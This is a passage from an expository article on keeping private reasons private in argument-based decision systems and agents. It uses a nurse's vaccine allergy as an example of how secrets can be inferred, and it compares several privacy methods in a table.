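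The method also works only if every private argument has a disclosable argument against it, as the hiking trip counts against Alice's worry. It doesn't work for the nurse's allergy if the allergy rules out the shot whatever anyone else says. It does work if she is allergic to egg and has read that the vaccine contains none, because she can disclose what she read and keep the allergy private. If a doctor replies that this year's vaccine does contain egg, she learns, without mentioning her allergy, that she can't have it.

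But the doctor may well guess the private reason. Gao and colleagues claim "perfect security", which means that the disclosed arguments give no information about the private ones. Their proof assumes that the listener considers infinitely many private arguments, all equally likely, so that each has a probability of zero before and after the disclosure. Real listeners consider only a few. If Bob can think of four possible worries about the ballet, each with a probability of 25%, and Caroline's hike is relevant to only one of them, he now knows which one Alice has. The protocol guarantees that nobody has to state a private argument, but others may still be able to work it out.

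### What secrecy costs everyone else

Participants cannot attack a reason they cannot see. Suppose the system lets V defeat B on the nurse's behalf without showing V to anyone. A colleague who was there when she had the reaction may know that an allergist later blamed her latex gloves. This would defeat V and reinstate B, but he cannot know that his information matters. If the system instead ignores V until she discloses it, a true objection can fail.

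It helps if a private reason affects only the person who holds it. An allergy can exempt the nurse from the shot without defeating B for the rest of the staff. The spoiled vaccine affects everybody, so the argument about it has to be public.

Even short answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. Suppose the nurse's agent says only whether she would accept a particular vaccine, and the hospital is considering eight possible reasons for her refusal. Three well-chosen questions, such as whether she would accept an egg-free shot or a nasal spray, can be enough to identify the reason, since three yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2³ = 8 possibilities. Totals can also reveal secrets. If the number of medical exemptions rises from six to seven on a day when only one nurse saw the doctor, everyone on the ward can work out whose exemption it was. A system should therefore count every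 answer against the same privacy budget, including answers given in earlier consultations, and publish totals only at long intervals and for large groups.

The obvious alternative is a trusted checker, such as an occupational health doctor, who could read the nurse's record, confirm the allergy and tell the hospital only that she is exempt. This deals with much of the problem, but the nurse has to trust the doctor's discretion, and her colleagues have to trust the doctor's judgement and independence from both sides. Software does not remove the need for trust either. Two of the eight people Di Scala and Yolum interviewed said their trust in the agent would depend on who had made it.

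Colleagues can still contribute if they submit a list of general objections before the doctor sees any records. One colleague might ask whether a specialist has confirmed the allergy, and another whether a different vaccine would be safe. The doctor then applies the same list to everyone who claims an exemption. An appeal to a second doctor would catch some mistakes without making the record public.

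| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure costs | The agent's next move has the best balance of outcome and privacy, by its own estimates | Whether the result is correct, and how much it will reveal in total |
| Hypotheses with a budget | Nobody exceeds her budget, and honest participants who share the rules get a fair result if their budgets cover all their information | Whether the result is fair when a budget runs out |
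| Release in stages | More sensitive levels stay closed until the agent has used up the less sensitive ones | Whether they stay closed after that, and whether the right side wins |
| Private store | Other agents cannot read the arguments in it | What to release, and whether the operator can read it |
| Joint decision protocol | It ends, any plan it returns is workable, and nobody has to state a private argument | Whether it finds a plan that exists, and what others can guess |
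| Trusted checker | If the checker is discreet, colleagues see only the verdict | Whether the verdict is right |

For the hospital, the doctor is the best choice for handling medical exemptions, and confidential reporting is better for problems with the refrigerator. The council can keep its offer private until the talks, as long as it does not also withhold facts about whether the vaccine works.
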